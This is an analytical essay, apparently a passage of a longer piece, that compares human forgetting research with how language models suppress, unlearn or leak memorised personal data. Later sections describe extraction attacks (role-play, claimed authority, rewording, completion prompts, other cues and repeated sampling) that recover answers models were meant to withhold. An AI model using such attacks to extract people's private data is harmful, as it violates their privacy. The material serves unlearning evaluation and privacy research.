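In negation-induced forgetting, people remember something they saw less well after correctly answering "no" to a question about it than after correctly answering "yes". Someone who saw a woman drink white wine and correctly denies that it was red may later forget the wine altogether. Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, gave models a 62-sentence story about two students, Montse and Jordi, and asked them to verify statements such as "The person who is an informatics student is Montse". After an unrelated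 coding task, the models had to recall as much of the story as they could.

In a pilot with 40 ChatGPT-3.5 conversations, some of them without the coding task, the model recalled less of what it had denied than of what it had affirmed (p = 0.03). With 100 runs each, GPT-4o mini showed a very small difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), and Llama 3 70B showed none (p = 0.92). The two newer models recalled almost everything, so the tests could have missed a real effect. Even apart from this limitation, the results are too inconsistent to establish a general property of language models.

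This effect has little in common with retrieval-induced forgetting except its name. It affects the facts that the questions were about, whereas retrieval-induced forgetting affects items that nobody asks about, such as Banana. Another of Capuano and colleagues' comparisons comes closer, because Llama recalled the sentences it had verified better than those that no question had mentioned. But verification may only have helped the verified sentences, as practice helped Orange. To show that it harmed the others, the experiment would have needed a second story without any questions as a baseline, like Drink–Rum in the experiments with people.

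### Related facts stored in the weights

The closest available evidence suggests that recalling related facts helps a language model retrieve a fact from its weights, whereas the human effect would predict that it hurts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that writing out reasoning before answering helped models even with simple factual questions that need no reasoning. The written reasoning often consisted of related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The model found more correct answers with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. In one case, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal until the context listed the first nine.

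Repeating the meaningless text "Let me think" for as long as the original reasoning also raised accuracy, from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The comparison with the fact list is therefore needed to separate the benefit of related facts from the benefit of more computation. The model's answers were right less often when its reasoning contained at least one false fact, even when comparing answers to the same question.

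People show a similar benefit when facts support one another, as in the experiment with the toucan passage. The names of nine kings narrow down who the tenth could be, while the word Orange reveals little about which other fruits were on the list. Gekhman and colleagues' result therefore does not show what happens when related facts compete and do not help to identify one another.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how two models internally process a question that asks for three answers, such as cities in a country. At each step, the middle and later layers raised the logits of all three answers, including those already given. The last few layers then lowered the logits of the answers already given, and the model produced a new one. The models therefore suppressed what they had just retrieved and promoted its competitors, which is the reverse of retrieval-induced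 forgetting, where retrieving one item suppresses its competitors. This suits the task, since a list should not repeat answers. The analysis covered only lists that were completely correct, so it excluded any case in which one answer had blocked another.

Stored facts may still compete without any retrieval practice. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 100% of questions correctly when the fact had fewer than 50 close neighbours in meaning, 25.7% when it had 50 to 200, and 11.3% when it had more than 1,000. This is a correlation across 14,267 questions, and facts with more close neighbours may also appear less often in the training text. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) found that adding 10,000 distractors produced human-like forgetting curves in a system that stores sentences as vectors and searches them by similarity. That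 system does not recall facts from a language model's weights, and the experiment included no retrieval practice.

### Forgetting through further training

Practice changes a person for longer than one conversation. The equivalent for a model is fine-tuning, and several findings suggest what effects it might have.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts about two groups of fictitious people, A and B, such as their home towns and employers. The answers for group A came from one half of a list of possible answers, and those for group B came from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. Recall of facts about B hardly changed.

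The explanation is that facts expressed in similar sentences have similar internal representations. In a simplified version of the model, the representations of any two facts overlap by about α. If δ is the average error signal from the new facts, each old fact's representation h moves at the rate

dh/dt = −α × δ

With α = 0.5, half of any correction the new facts share carries over to every old fact. Here the shared correction favoured group B's half of the answers, so those answers outscored the correct ones for group A, even though the old facts had kept their positions relative to one another. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interfered with them too, and training reversed it. Subtracting the average shift from the logits removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

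Palit and colleagues found the same sequence in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when they taught it random facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products instead, the old facts did not recover by themselves. Removing one direction from each weight update brought most of them back, so those facts were also still stored in the model but inaccessible.

This isn't retrieval-induced forgetting, because the model learned new facts instead of practising old ones, and its recall of facts about unrelated people also got worse. Group B, whose answers competed most directly with the new ones, was affected least at first. The missing experiment could use a similar design, but it would need to test recall more than once, since a single test during the collapse would make the old facts look erased.

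According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model forgets a stored fact when it starts to rank a wrong answer above the right one, for instance Greece above Italy as the country for Milan. The paper predicts that new training disturbs an old fact more when the representation of the fact's subject overlaps more with those of the new subjects. Facts about the same person share a subject, so training on some of them could affect the others more than it affects facts about anyone else.

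### The missing experiment

To test facts stored in a model's weights, a researcher could invent 1,000 people and give each a phone number and six towns where they have lived. Each person corresponds to a category such as Fruit, and the towns correspond to its members. The researcher would assign the towns at random so that, unlike with the kings of Nepal, knowing one would not help to identify another. The researcher would then train a model on short texts about these people until it recalled perhaps 70% of the facts, because a loss could go unnoticed if recall were near perfect, as may have happened in the negation experiments.

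For half of the people, the model would then practise recalling three of each person's six towns, given the person's name and the town's first letters. The other three towns would be the competitors, and the towns of the remaining 500 people would be the baseline. Different copies of the model would practise different towns, so that each town served in every role. With 1,500 competitors and 3,000 baseline towns, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 1.6 percentage points if the answers were independent, so a loss of five points would be easy to detect.

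In the first version, practice happens in the context. The researcher then asks about competitors and baseline towns one at a time in the same context, again giving first letters, because a model that lists towns freely would avoid those it has already named. A separate cue, such as a club membership number learned with each person, would test cue independence. The researcher then repeats the questions in a fresh context. The weights have not changed, so the model must give the same answer probabilities there as before practice, and this test therefore checks the procedure.

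In the second version, practice takes place by fine-tuning, and the tests use fresh contexts. Standard training on a correct answer changes the logit of each possible answer j in proportion to

(1 if j is the answer being trained, otherwise 0) − p(j)

Suppose the cue is "One town where Mira Holt has lived is", and the model gives the practised town a probability of 0.6, a second true town 0.3 and a third 0.01. Training pushes the first up in proportion to 0.4, the second down in proportion to 0.3 and the third down in proportion to 0.01. The strongest competitor loses most, as in the human experiments. But this happens partly because the probabilities of all answers to one cue must add up to 1, so recall from the practice cue cannot show whether a town has been blocked or weakened. Using the first letters and the membership number as cues would make the test more informative.

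Training on supplied answers also resembles restudy more than retrieval. A second copy of the model could instead attempt each answer itself and receive a reward for correct ones. Comparing the two copies would test whether forgetting depends on retrieval, a comparison the context version does not allow. The researcher would test both copies repeatedly during training to catch any collapse and recovery.

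| Practice | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | Competitors below baseline in the same context | Recalling some stored facts impairs access to related ones, as in people |
| In the context | Competitors above baseline in the same context | Related facts help one another even when they do not identify one another |
| In the context | No difference in the same context | Practice in the context causes no such forgetting with this material |
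| In the context | Any real change in a fresh context | A fault in the procedure, such as saved chat history |
| By fine-tuning | Competitors and baseline fall equally | General forgetting |
| By fine-tuning | Competitors below baseline only with the practice cue | Blocking by the practised towns |
| By fine-tuning | Competitors below baseline with the membership number too | Forgetting that does not depend on the cue |
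| By fine-tuning | Phone numbers of practised people also below baseline | Forgetting that spreads beyond rival answers |

Even when recall fails with every cue, the model may have lost access to a fact rather than the fact itself. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer recovered 40% to 65% of facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 15% of facts they had not encoded. The researcher would therefore ask again with reasoning switched on. For any towns still missing, the researcher could then run a relearning test on the model and a reference model. Faster relearning than in the reference model would show that the weights had retained some information, but equal speed would not prove erasure, for the same reason as in people.

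## The argument from human forgetting to prompts, premise by premise

Until someone runs that experiment on a model's stored facts, the human findings can serve only as an argument by analogy. Applied to Anna Berg's phone number, it has three steps:

1. In people, retrieval-induced forgetting makes a memory unreachable without destroying it.
2. A suppressing prompt makes a memorised phone number unreachable in a similar way.
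3. The number therefore survives in the model, and someone can recover it.

The conclusion is true, but the two premises do little to support it. Even when an answer has stopped appearing in both cases, an analogy like this works only if the memory survives for the same reason in both.

### Whether the human memory survives

Students in the original experiment still recalled more than a third of the competitors, so "unreachable" is too strong. Psychologists also disagree about whether practice leaves a competitor's memory trace intact, suppresses it or weakens it.

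A common argument that the suppressed memories survive is that the forgetting wears off. Meixensperger and Bäuml, in *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, tested this with 192 people, who studied 36 words and practised some of them. Separate groups of 48 took the final test after 1 minute, 4 hours, 24 hours or 7 days, always recalling competitors before practised words. The forgetting was clear after a minute (0.78 standard deviations) and smaller after four hours (0.30). It was no longer significant after 24 hours (0.18) or seven days (0.01). A second experiment, with 128 people and different words, gave the same pattern. Storm and colleagues did find forgetting after a week, but they had people practise five times instead of three.

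Meixensperger and Bäuml also fitted a curve to each kind of word:

r(t) = a × (1 + t)^(−b)

Here r is the proportion recalled t hours after practice, a is the starting level and b is the rate of forgetting. Competitors started lower than baseline items, but people forgot them more slowly. In an invented example, baseline items have a = 70% and b = 0.10, and competitors have a = 55% and b = 0.05. After 24 hours, people recall 51% of baseline items and 47% of competitors. After seven days, they recall 42% and 43%. The gap has closed even though recall of the competitors also fell.

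The forgetting of competitors could slow because suppression lifts while ordinary forgetting continues, because competition from the practised words weakens, or because the shift in context comes to matter less. Meixensperger and Bäuml conclude that their results contradict only the versions of the accounts in which inhibition never lifts or blocking by the practised words never weakens.

Other experiments give better evidence that forgotten words can remain in memory. In *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information*, people restudied part of a list after time had lowered their recall of it. Their recall of the words they had not restudied rose to about its level just after the original study, so some record of those words must have remained. Because the experiment tested forgetting over time, it makes the first premise more plausible but does not establish it for words forgotten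 through the retrieval of related ones.

### Whether a prompt works in a similar way

A prompt can resemble human forgetting in one respect. It may leave the score of Berg's number unchanged and make a refusal score higher, just as a stronger memory of Orange can block recall of Banana while the memory of Banana stays intact. The differences are larger than this similarity.

Retrieval-induced forgetting in humans outlasts the retrieval practice that causes it. Meixensperger and Bäuml's participants still recalled fewer competitors four hours after they finished practising. By contrast, a suppressing prompt works only while it is in the model's context.

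The human effect is also an unintended by-product of recall, and people may be unable to prevent it. Scotti and Maxcey (2021), in *What do laboratory-forgetting paradigms tell us about use-inspired forgetting?*, describe earlier research on a picture version, in which recognising some pictures makes people worse at recognising related ones. The forgetting still occurred when participants knew about the effect beforehand and had been told to prevent it. The effect of a plain suppressing prompt, by contrast, depends on the instruction it contains. If the operator changed "never give out this number" to "always give out this number", the same mechanism would produce the opposite result.

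A closer match for a student who practises Orange would be a model that discusses Berg's tennis results and then becomes worse at producing her phone number.

### Why the conclusion is true anyway

A prompt does not change the weights, so they still encode whatever they encoded about Berg's number before the complaint. This is true whether or not retrieval practice destroys memories in people, so findings on that question neither strengthen nor weaken the case that her number can be recovered.

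With fixed weights and the same prompt, the number does not resurface by itself after a day, and a long series of refusals does not weaken the memory. The analogy with human forgetting could mislead someone into expecting either. The fixed-weights argument establishes that the prompt removed nothing, but it does not establish that the model had memorised the number in the first place.

### Instructions to forget

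Psychologists have also studied forgetting on request, which is closer to what an operator wants from a prompt. In list-method directed forgetting, people study a list, are told to forget it, study a second list, and then unexpectedly have to recall the first. Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), in *List-method directed forgetting*, ran a version with 400 students, who each studied 16 words. For half of them, the experimenter staged a computer crash, told them it was the wrong list and asked them to forget it. The others had to keep remembering it. Some students in each group then learned a second list, while the rest counted backwards. The table gives recall of the first list.

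| Delay before the test | Second list | Instruction to remember | Instruction to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Yes | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| 30 seconds | No | 54.6% | 57.3% |
| 20 minutes | Yes | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| 20 minutes | No | 48.8% | 51.8% |

The instruction caused forgetting only when students then learned something else. A suppressing prompt affects the next answer without any replacement material.

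The words also remained in memory. In another experiment, 312 students had to pick out the studied words from a mixture of old and new ones. To calculate the score, Abel and colleagues subtracted the share of new words the students called old from the share of old words they recognised. After 30 seconds, the score was 0.65 with the instruction to forget and 0.63 with the instruction to remember. After 24 hours, it was 0.34 and 0.33, respectively.

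The instruction to forget may work by changing people's mental context. In the experiment reported in *A neural signature of contextually mediated intentional forgetting*, participants saw pictures of scenes between the words of the first list. When they had been told to forget that list, brain scans showed less scene-related activity during the second list, as if they had left the first list's context behind. This is more like Wang and Sun's fake exchange, which marked earlier values as part of a finished task, than like an instruction to refuse. But a change of context is probably not the whole explanation. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work in which directed forgetting lasted 24 hours, while the forgetting caused by imagining another place had disappeared after 20 minutes.

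Material that people cannot recollect can still influence them. *The more "mental miles" traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* discusses the false fame effect, in which people mistake an ordinary name for a famous one because it feels familiar and they don't remember reading it earlier. It also cites a directed-forgetting experiment in which telling people to forget information impaired their recall and led them to make errors about its source. Failing to produce an item on request is therefore weak evidence that it no longer affects behaviour.

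### Keeping a memory out of mind

The think/no-think task resembles Berg's case more closely because people have to stop a particular response to a particular cue. In *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, Liu, Hulbert and colleagues (2021) ran it with 497 students, who first learned pairs of weakly related words. In the next phase, the students saw the cues for 16 pairs in red, twelve times each for three seconds, and had to keep the other word out of mind. For another 16 pairs, they saw the cue in green and had to recall the other word. A further 16 pairs did not appear in this phase and served as the baseline.

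| Test | Baseline | Kept out of mind | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | 78% | 70% | 84% |
| New cue | 48% | 42% | 43% |

Suppression reduced recall with both the original cue and a new one, and Liu and colleagues interpret the loss with the new cue as support for inhibition. But the new cue also worked less well for words that students had repeatedly recalled. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice tied those words more closely to their original cues. Recall with a new cue can therefore fall without any attempt at suppression.

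Students also reported how often they had broken the rules by checking whether they still remembered a word. The average score was 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 12. Students who checked more forgot less (r = −0.209), but checking accounted for only about 4% of the variation in forgetting. The 39 students who scored 4 or more showed no significant forgetting. When tested with the original cue, the 15 who scored at least 5 even remembered the words they should have suppressed better than the baseline words. Expecting a test made no difference to forgetting (r = 0.013), although students who expected one checked slightly more often.

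A language model can also fail to follow an instruction, but if its weights are fixed, refusing or leaking the number even a thousand times doesn't change how strongly the model encodes it. A person told to keep a word out of mind may strengthen the memory by silently checking it, or weaken it by following the instruction. *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* (Anderson and Hanslmayr, 2014) reports that this forgetting increases with the number of attempts, lasts at least 24 hours and may be gone after a week.

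### Withholding a known answer

The closest human parallel is a receptionist who knows Berg's number but says "I can't give that out." The receptionist has not forgotten the number, would give it if the employer changed the rule, and may reveal it to a caller who asks cleverly enough. The comparison assumes only that an instruction makes one of the model's responses more likely than another, not that the model has a receptionist's intentions.

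Memory researchers usually treat withholding as a nuisance. Scotti and Maxcey encountered it when they compared intentional and incidental forgetting in the same 48 students. The students saw 90 pictures, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it, and then practised recognising some of the pictures they were told to remember. At the final test, they correctly recognised 76.4% of the baseline pictures, 65.0% of the unpractised pictures related to practised ones, and 60.8% of the pictures they were told to forget.

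A few students answered "new" to every picture in the last group. Scotti and Maxcey suspected that some of them had recognised pictures but answered "new" because they associated those pictures with the instruction to forget. Forgetting alone would rarely produce a score of zero. A student who mistakes 20% of new pictures for old ones should still call about six of 30 completely forgotten pictures old, and the probability of calling none old would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. The same comparison can reveal suppression in a language model, if the model gives the true number less often than one that never saw it.

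In a second experiment, Scotti and Maxcey added the responses "old, with an instruction to forget" and "old, with an instruction to remember", so that nobody had to call a recognised picture "new". Incidental forgetting was then larger than intentional forgetting. How much people seem to forget intentionally therefore depends partly on whether the test lets them report what they remember. A chatbot's refusal is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may still store the data it doesn't output.

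### Training a model to give another answer

The analogy with retrieval-induced forgetting is stronger when a developer changes the weights. Practising Orange gives it an advantage over Banana. Similarly, a developer can train a model to answer the question about Berg with a refusal or a fake number. Strengthening that answer makes the true number less likely, and the effect outlasts the session.

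The worked example with three possible answers shows how this differs from a prompt. Suppose training adjusts the logits directly, in small steps, until the model refuses 95% of the time. Each step lowers the logit z of each number in proportion to its probability and raises the refusal's logit by the same total. The logit of the more likely number therefore falls faster. For both numbers, exp(−z) grows at the same rate, so the difference between the two values stays at exp(−2) − exp(−5) ≈ 0.129. This difference, the 95% refusal rate and the logits' constant sum of 10 determine the final logits.

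| Answer | Original model | With the prompt | After training to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 84.4% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Wrong number | 4.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Refusal | 11.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| True number compared with wrong number | 20 times as likely | 20 times as likely | 2.7 times as likely |

The prompted and the trained model refuse equally often, but training has removed most of the true number's advantage over the wrong one. Some of the advantage remains because training pushes the true number's probability down less strongly as that number becomes less likely. Similarly, in Norman and colleagues' network model, practice damages the competitor's trace without erasing it. In a real model, the answers share weights, and training might instead make the model refuse questions about Berg in general. That would lower the probability of both numbers alike, as the prompt does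 here.

The choice of alternative answer seems to matter. In *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to protect the phone numbers of 468 people. They added up the rates at which their attacks produced each person's exact number. Across three kinds of attack, this total averaged 66.7 before any protection. Training the model to answer "dummy" lowered it to 53.3, while training it on fake phone numbers lowered it to 20.2. This result fits the idea of practising a competitor, because a fake number competes with the true one for the same place in the same kind of sentence.

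The fit is still imperfect, because training on a supplied answer resembles restudy, which causes little forgetting in people, and because the developer deliberately targets the true number. A closer parallel is thought substitution, a version of the think/no-think task in which people respond to the cue by retrieving a different memory. Anderson, Crespo-Garcia and Subbulakshmi (2024), in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Inhibitory Control of Thought*, distinguish it from direct suppression, in which people stop the memory without thinking of anything else. Anderson and Hanslmayr describe an experiment in which both groups forgot about equally, but only direct suppression reduced activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in retrieving memories. Equal forgetting can thus come from different processes, as can equal refusal rates in the table above.

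### Unlearning methods inspired by human forgetting

Kuo and colleagues took the idea for their own method from anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people cannot form new memories but keep those from before its onset. The method looks for the digit that does most to make the rest of a number predictable. For each token k, it calculates

D_k = (H_k − H_{k+1}) / H_k

where H_k is the model's prediction error on that token. If the error is 2.0 on the third digit of Berg's number and 0.2 on the fourth, D₃ is 0.9. The method applies gradient ascent only to the token with the highest value and then trains the model on a fake number to repair the damage to its other abilities.

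This reduced the total for exact matches to zero in the main attacks, with little loss in the quality of the model's emails. But when attackers supplied the true number up to and including the critical digit, the total was 9.8. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses if few digits remained, but the result suggests that the weights still encoded the rest of some numbers. The comparison with amnesia is also loose, because anterograde amnesia prevents people from storing new memories, while unlearning has to remove an existing one.

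Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, draw directly on directed forgetting and the think/no-think task. They describe human memory suppression as a process of "blur + reinforce", which makes some memories harder to distinguish while strengthening others. In simplified form, their method minimises

(1 − λ) × C + λ × I

C is the loss of usefulness, and I measures how much the model's results reveal about whether the data to be forgotten contributed to them. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to forgetting. Xu and Strohmer prove guarantees for this method that hold whether or not human memory works as they describe. For individual records, an auditor can check their criterion using only observable outputs and the original data. This makes the criterion practical, but meeting it does not establish that the model's weights carry no further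 information.

### What the accounts predict

If a suppressed phone number behaved like a competitor in human memory, the three main accounts would predict different results in further tests. Their predictions for nearby facts are especially uncertain. Hulbert and Anderson cite evidence that retrieval practice can impair memory for related words, even words that people never studied in the experiment. When facts support one another, practice can instead improve memory for related facts. *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation* cites an improvement of 9–11% after 24 hours.

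The last column of the table describes a model after someone has removed the suppressing prompt. While the prompt is in place, the results depend on its wording and on how the model follows it, and the prompt may also suppress facts it was not meant to cover.

| Test | Inhibition account | Interference account | Context account | Fixed weights, prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cue | Recall is still impaired | Recall is normal, unless a rival also disrupts recovery of the word | Recall is normal if the cue does not lead back to the practice context | Same answer probabilities as before the prompt |
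| Recognition test | Recognition is impaired, unless seeing the item releases it from inhibition | Little or no impairment, because the item is supplied | The item is familiar, but people may not recollect studying it | The model prefers the true value as strongly as before |
| Relearning | Fast if the suppressed trace survives | Fast, because the trace is intact | Fast, because the trace is intact | No relearning needed for anything the model could already produce |
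| Delay | Forgetting fades if inhibition lifts, and otherwise lasts | Forgetting fades if competition weakens, and otherwise lasts | Forgetting fades as the difference between contexts matters less | No change, however long the delay |
| Nearby facts | Facts that competed during practice are impaired | Facts that share a cue with the strengthened answer are impaired | Unpractised facts are impaired if their cues lead to the practice context | No change |

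## Tests that question the model from outside

The most direct way to check such predictions is to question the model and look at its answers, as psychologists do with people. This requires no access to the weights, although some tests use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Such tests can show that a model still gives out Anna Berg's number but, like recall tests in people, they cannot prove that the number is gone.

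### Asking again without the prompt

The operator can delete the suppressing prompt and ask for Berg's number again in a fresh session, with no stored messages that contain it. If the model gives the correct number, the prompt was suppressing it.

If the number does not appear, the model may never have memorised it well enough to answer that question. An output filter or earlier training to refuse could also be blocking it. Only the operator, or someone with a copy of the weights, can run this test, so Berg or a regulator would have to rely on the operator's report. The test also does not help when a developer has trained the refusal into the weights.

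### Asking with other cues

Just as psychologists test Banana with the cue Monkey, a tester can ask for Berg's number in another language, use her maiden name, or, if she is the club's treasurer, ask for the treasurer's number. The tester can also give the number and ask whose it is. A filter may recognise only the expected question, and training may have weakened only the association between the number and the cue used in training. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe models that refuse the original question but reveal the same fact when someone rephrases it, asks indirectly or adds clues.

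If no new cue retrieves Berg's number, the suppression is at least broad. But a model that still stores the number would also pass this test if it refused all questions about her.

### Asking many times

Repeated tests reveal more than a single one, in people as in models. In people, each attempt can also change the memory, but with fixed weights, attempts in fresh sessions are independent. If the number appears with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

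1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example with three possible answers, the prompted model gave the true number 4.7% of the time, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts is about 91%. The model trained to refuse gave it 3.6% of the time, so the chance is about 84%.

Even a long run of refusals does not show that a model will never leak the data. After n refusals in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the probability of a leak on each attempt is below about 3/n. Fifty refusals are consistent with a probability of up to about 6%, and ruling out a probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 refusals. If the software always picks the most probable token, repeating the same question produces the same answer, so the tester must turn on random sampling or vary the wording.

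An attacker also has to recognise the true number among the answers. This is easy with the prompted model, which gives the true number 20 times as often as the wrong one, but harder with the trained model, which gives it only 2.7 times as often.

### Ranking the true answer against false ones

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can give it something like a recognition test, without waiting for a rare answer to appear. Staufer does this with WikiMem, his collection of sentence templates. He fills each template with the true value, such as a person's occupation, and with up to 100 false ones, then checks whether the model ranks the true value first.

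Raw probabilities would favour common values, because "teacher" is a likely occupation for anyone. Staufer therefore corrects for what the model predicts for a generic person and for people with similar names. Let NLL be the negative log-likelihood of a sentence, which is higher the less probable the model finds it. The score for person h and value v is

s(h, v) = [NLL(generic, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × mean[NLL(generic, v) − NLL(similar name, v)]

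Staufer sets α to 1. The generic person then cancels out, which leaves

s(h, v) = mean NLL(similar name, v) − NLL(h, v)

Suppose "Anna Berg's occupation is dentist" has an NLL of 14, and the sentence averages 17 when similar names replace hers. For "teacher", the figures are 12 and 12.5. The model assigns "teacher" a higher probability, but "dentist" gets the higher score (17 − 14 = 3, against 12.5 − 12 = 0.5) because it is more specific to Berg.

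Staufer tested each fact with 11 phrasings. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of cases for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. When he counted a fact as memorised if any phrasing succeeded, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. He suggests that this lenient count may suit the GDPR better, since one successful question is enough to obtain the data.

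The lenient count also makes lucky matches more likely. A true value that competes with 100 equally likely false ones comes first by chance about 1% of the time with one phrasing, and about 10% of the time in at least one of 11 independent phrasings. A name can also suggest several of the five properties tested, which were occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. The correction for similar names should remove some of this advantage, but Staufer's examples are scrambled names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe", which may not suggest the same nationality or gender.

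For Berg, a tester could rank her number against 100 random numbers in the same format. A prompt that only makes refusal more likely would not affect the ranking. If the true number ranked in the middle, that prompt would give it no detectable advantage, though another might. Ranking last under many phrasings of the prompt would suggest suppression.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to refuse whenever a question resembled the material to be forgotten. The model was a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 trained on facts about invented authors. The instruction raised its score from 0.07 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more forgetting. A reference model scored 0.62. The score depends partly on the probabilities of the true answers, which the instruction left largely unchanged.

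The instruction also did not keep most of the words of the true answers out of the replies. The overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the untreated model. A plain refusal would share hardly any words with the true answer, so this small model probably failed to follow the instruction much of the time.

Turani and colleagues' own method also leaves the weights unchanged but alters the activations while the model runs. It scored 0.68, slightly above the reference model, although they acknowledge that the facts remain in the weights.

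### Forget Quality in the Microsoft and UMass study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared prompts with methods that change the model's weights. The researchers used the benchmark from *TOFU* (2024), which has 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all the authors, then applied six unlearning methods to forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

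In-context unlearning, which puts false answers in the context, and soft prompts don't change the model's weights. Of the four methods that do, NPO and SimNPO make the true answers less probable, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the material. The table gives each method's Forget Quality, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
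|---|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| Soft prompts | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based methods get worse as the forget set grows. But Forget Quality is a p-value, and p-values tend to fall as the sample grows even if the difference between two models stays the same.

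A tester first finds the truth ratio for every question in the forget set. This is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, with the probabilities adjusted for answer length. The tester then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a reference model. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If D is 0.20, the share of questions below some truth ratio differs by 20 percentage points between the models. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

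*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for n questions:

Forget Quality ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

If D stayed at 0.20, the score would drop from about 0.40 with 40 questions to about 0.0000002 with 400. Solving the formula for D gives the gap that corresponds to each published score. The last two columns show the same model without unlearning, using scores from *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). That study used a separately trained copy of the model, so the comparison with the other columns is approximate.

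| Questions | In-context: score | Gap | Soft prompts: score | Gap | No unlearning: score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.405 | 0.20 | 0.266 | 0.22 | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.40 |

As the forget set grows, the untreated model's score falls sharply although its gap hardly changes. For both prompt-based methods, the gap shrinks. The falling scores therefore do not show that prompts work less well with larger forget sets. Turani and colleagues say more generally that Forget Quality measures "detectability rather than magnitude".

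Comparing methods on the same forget set is fairer. With 400 questions, the gap between the truth ratios of the four weight-changing methods and those of the reference model was only about 0.03 to 0.06, smaller than for the prompted models. Soft prompts also did the most damage to other knowledge, scoring about 0.23 for general usefulness, compared with 0.445 for in-context unlearning and 0.48 to 0.53 for the weight-changing methods.

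A high score on a small forget set is weak evidence of forgetting. By the usual criterion, a model passes if its score is above 0.05. With 40 questions, a model passes with any gap up to about 0.30, and even the untreated model had a gap of only 0.35. With 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10. The score also depends strongly on which wording of the true answer the test uses, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

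### Adversarial questions

Forget Quality uses plain questions, so Gupta and colleagues also tried to make models altered by the four weight-changing methods reveal the 40 answers in the smallest forget set. A second language model wrote eight kinds of attack and revised those that failed. The attacks included giving the target model a role to play, claiming special authority, rewording the question and asking for a text to be completed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

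| Method | Forget Quality | Average success of attacks | Range across kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% to 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% to 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% to 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% to 95.0% |

Without unlearning, the attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time, so near-perfect Forget Quality came with only slightly better resistance to attack. For RMU the difference was 3.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 40 questions. Microsoft Research's post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

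One of the researchers checked ten replies without knowing the judge's scores and disagreed with three of them. The judge had counted two replies that gave false facts as leaks and had missed one that contained the true answer. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies to cover different methods and attacks, so the sample does not give a reliable error rate.

Gupta and colleagues did not attack the two prompt-based methods, reasoning that the methods' Forget Quality had fallen to nearly zero on larger forget sets. This is a weak reason, because the attacks used the smallest forget set, where both methods scored well above 0.05, and the fall on larger sets reflects the larger number of questions. It therefore remains unknown how well prompt-based methods resist these attacks compared with changes to the weights.

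### Questions in other languages

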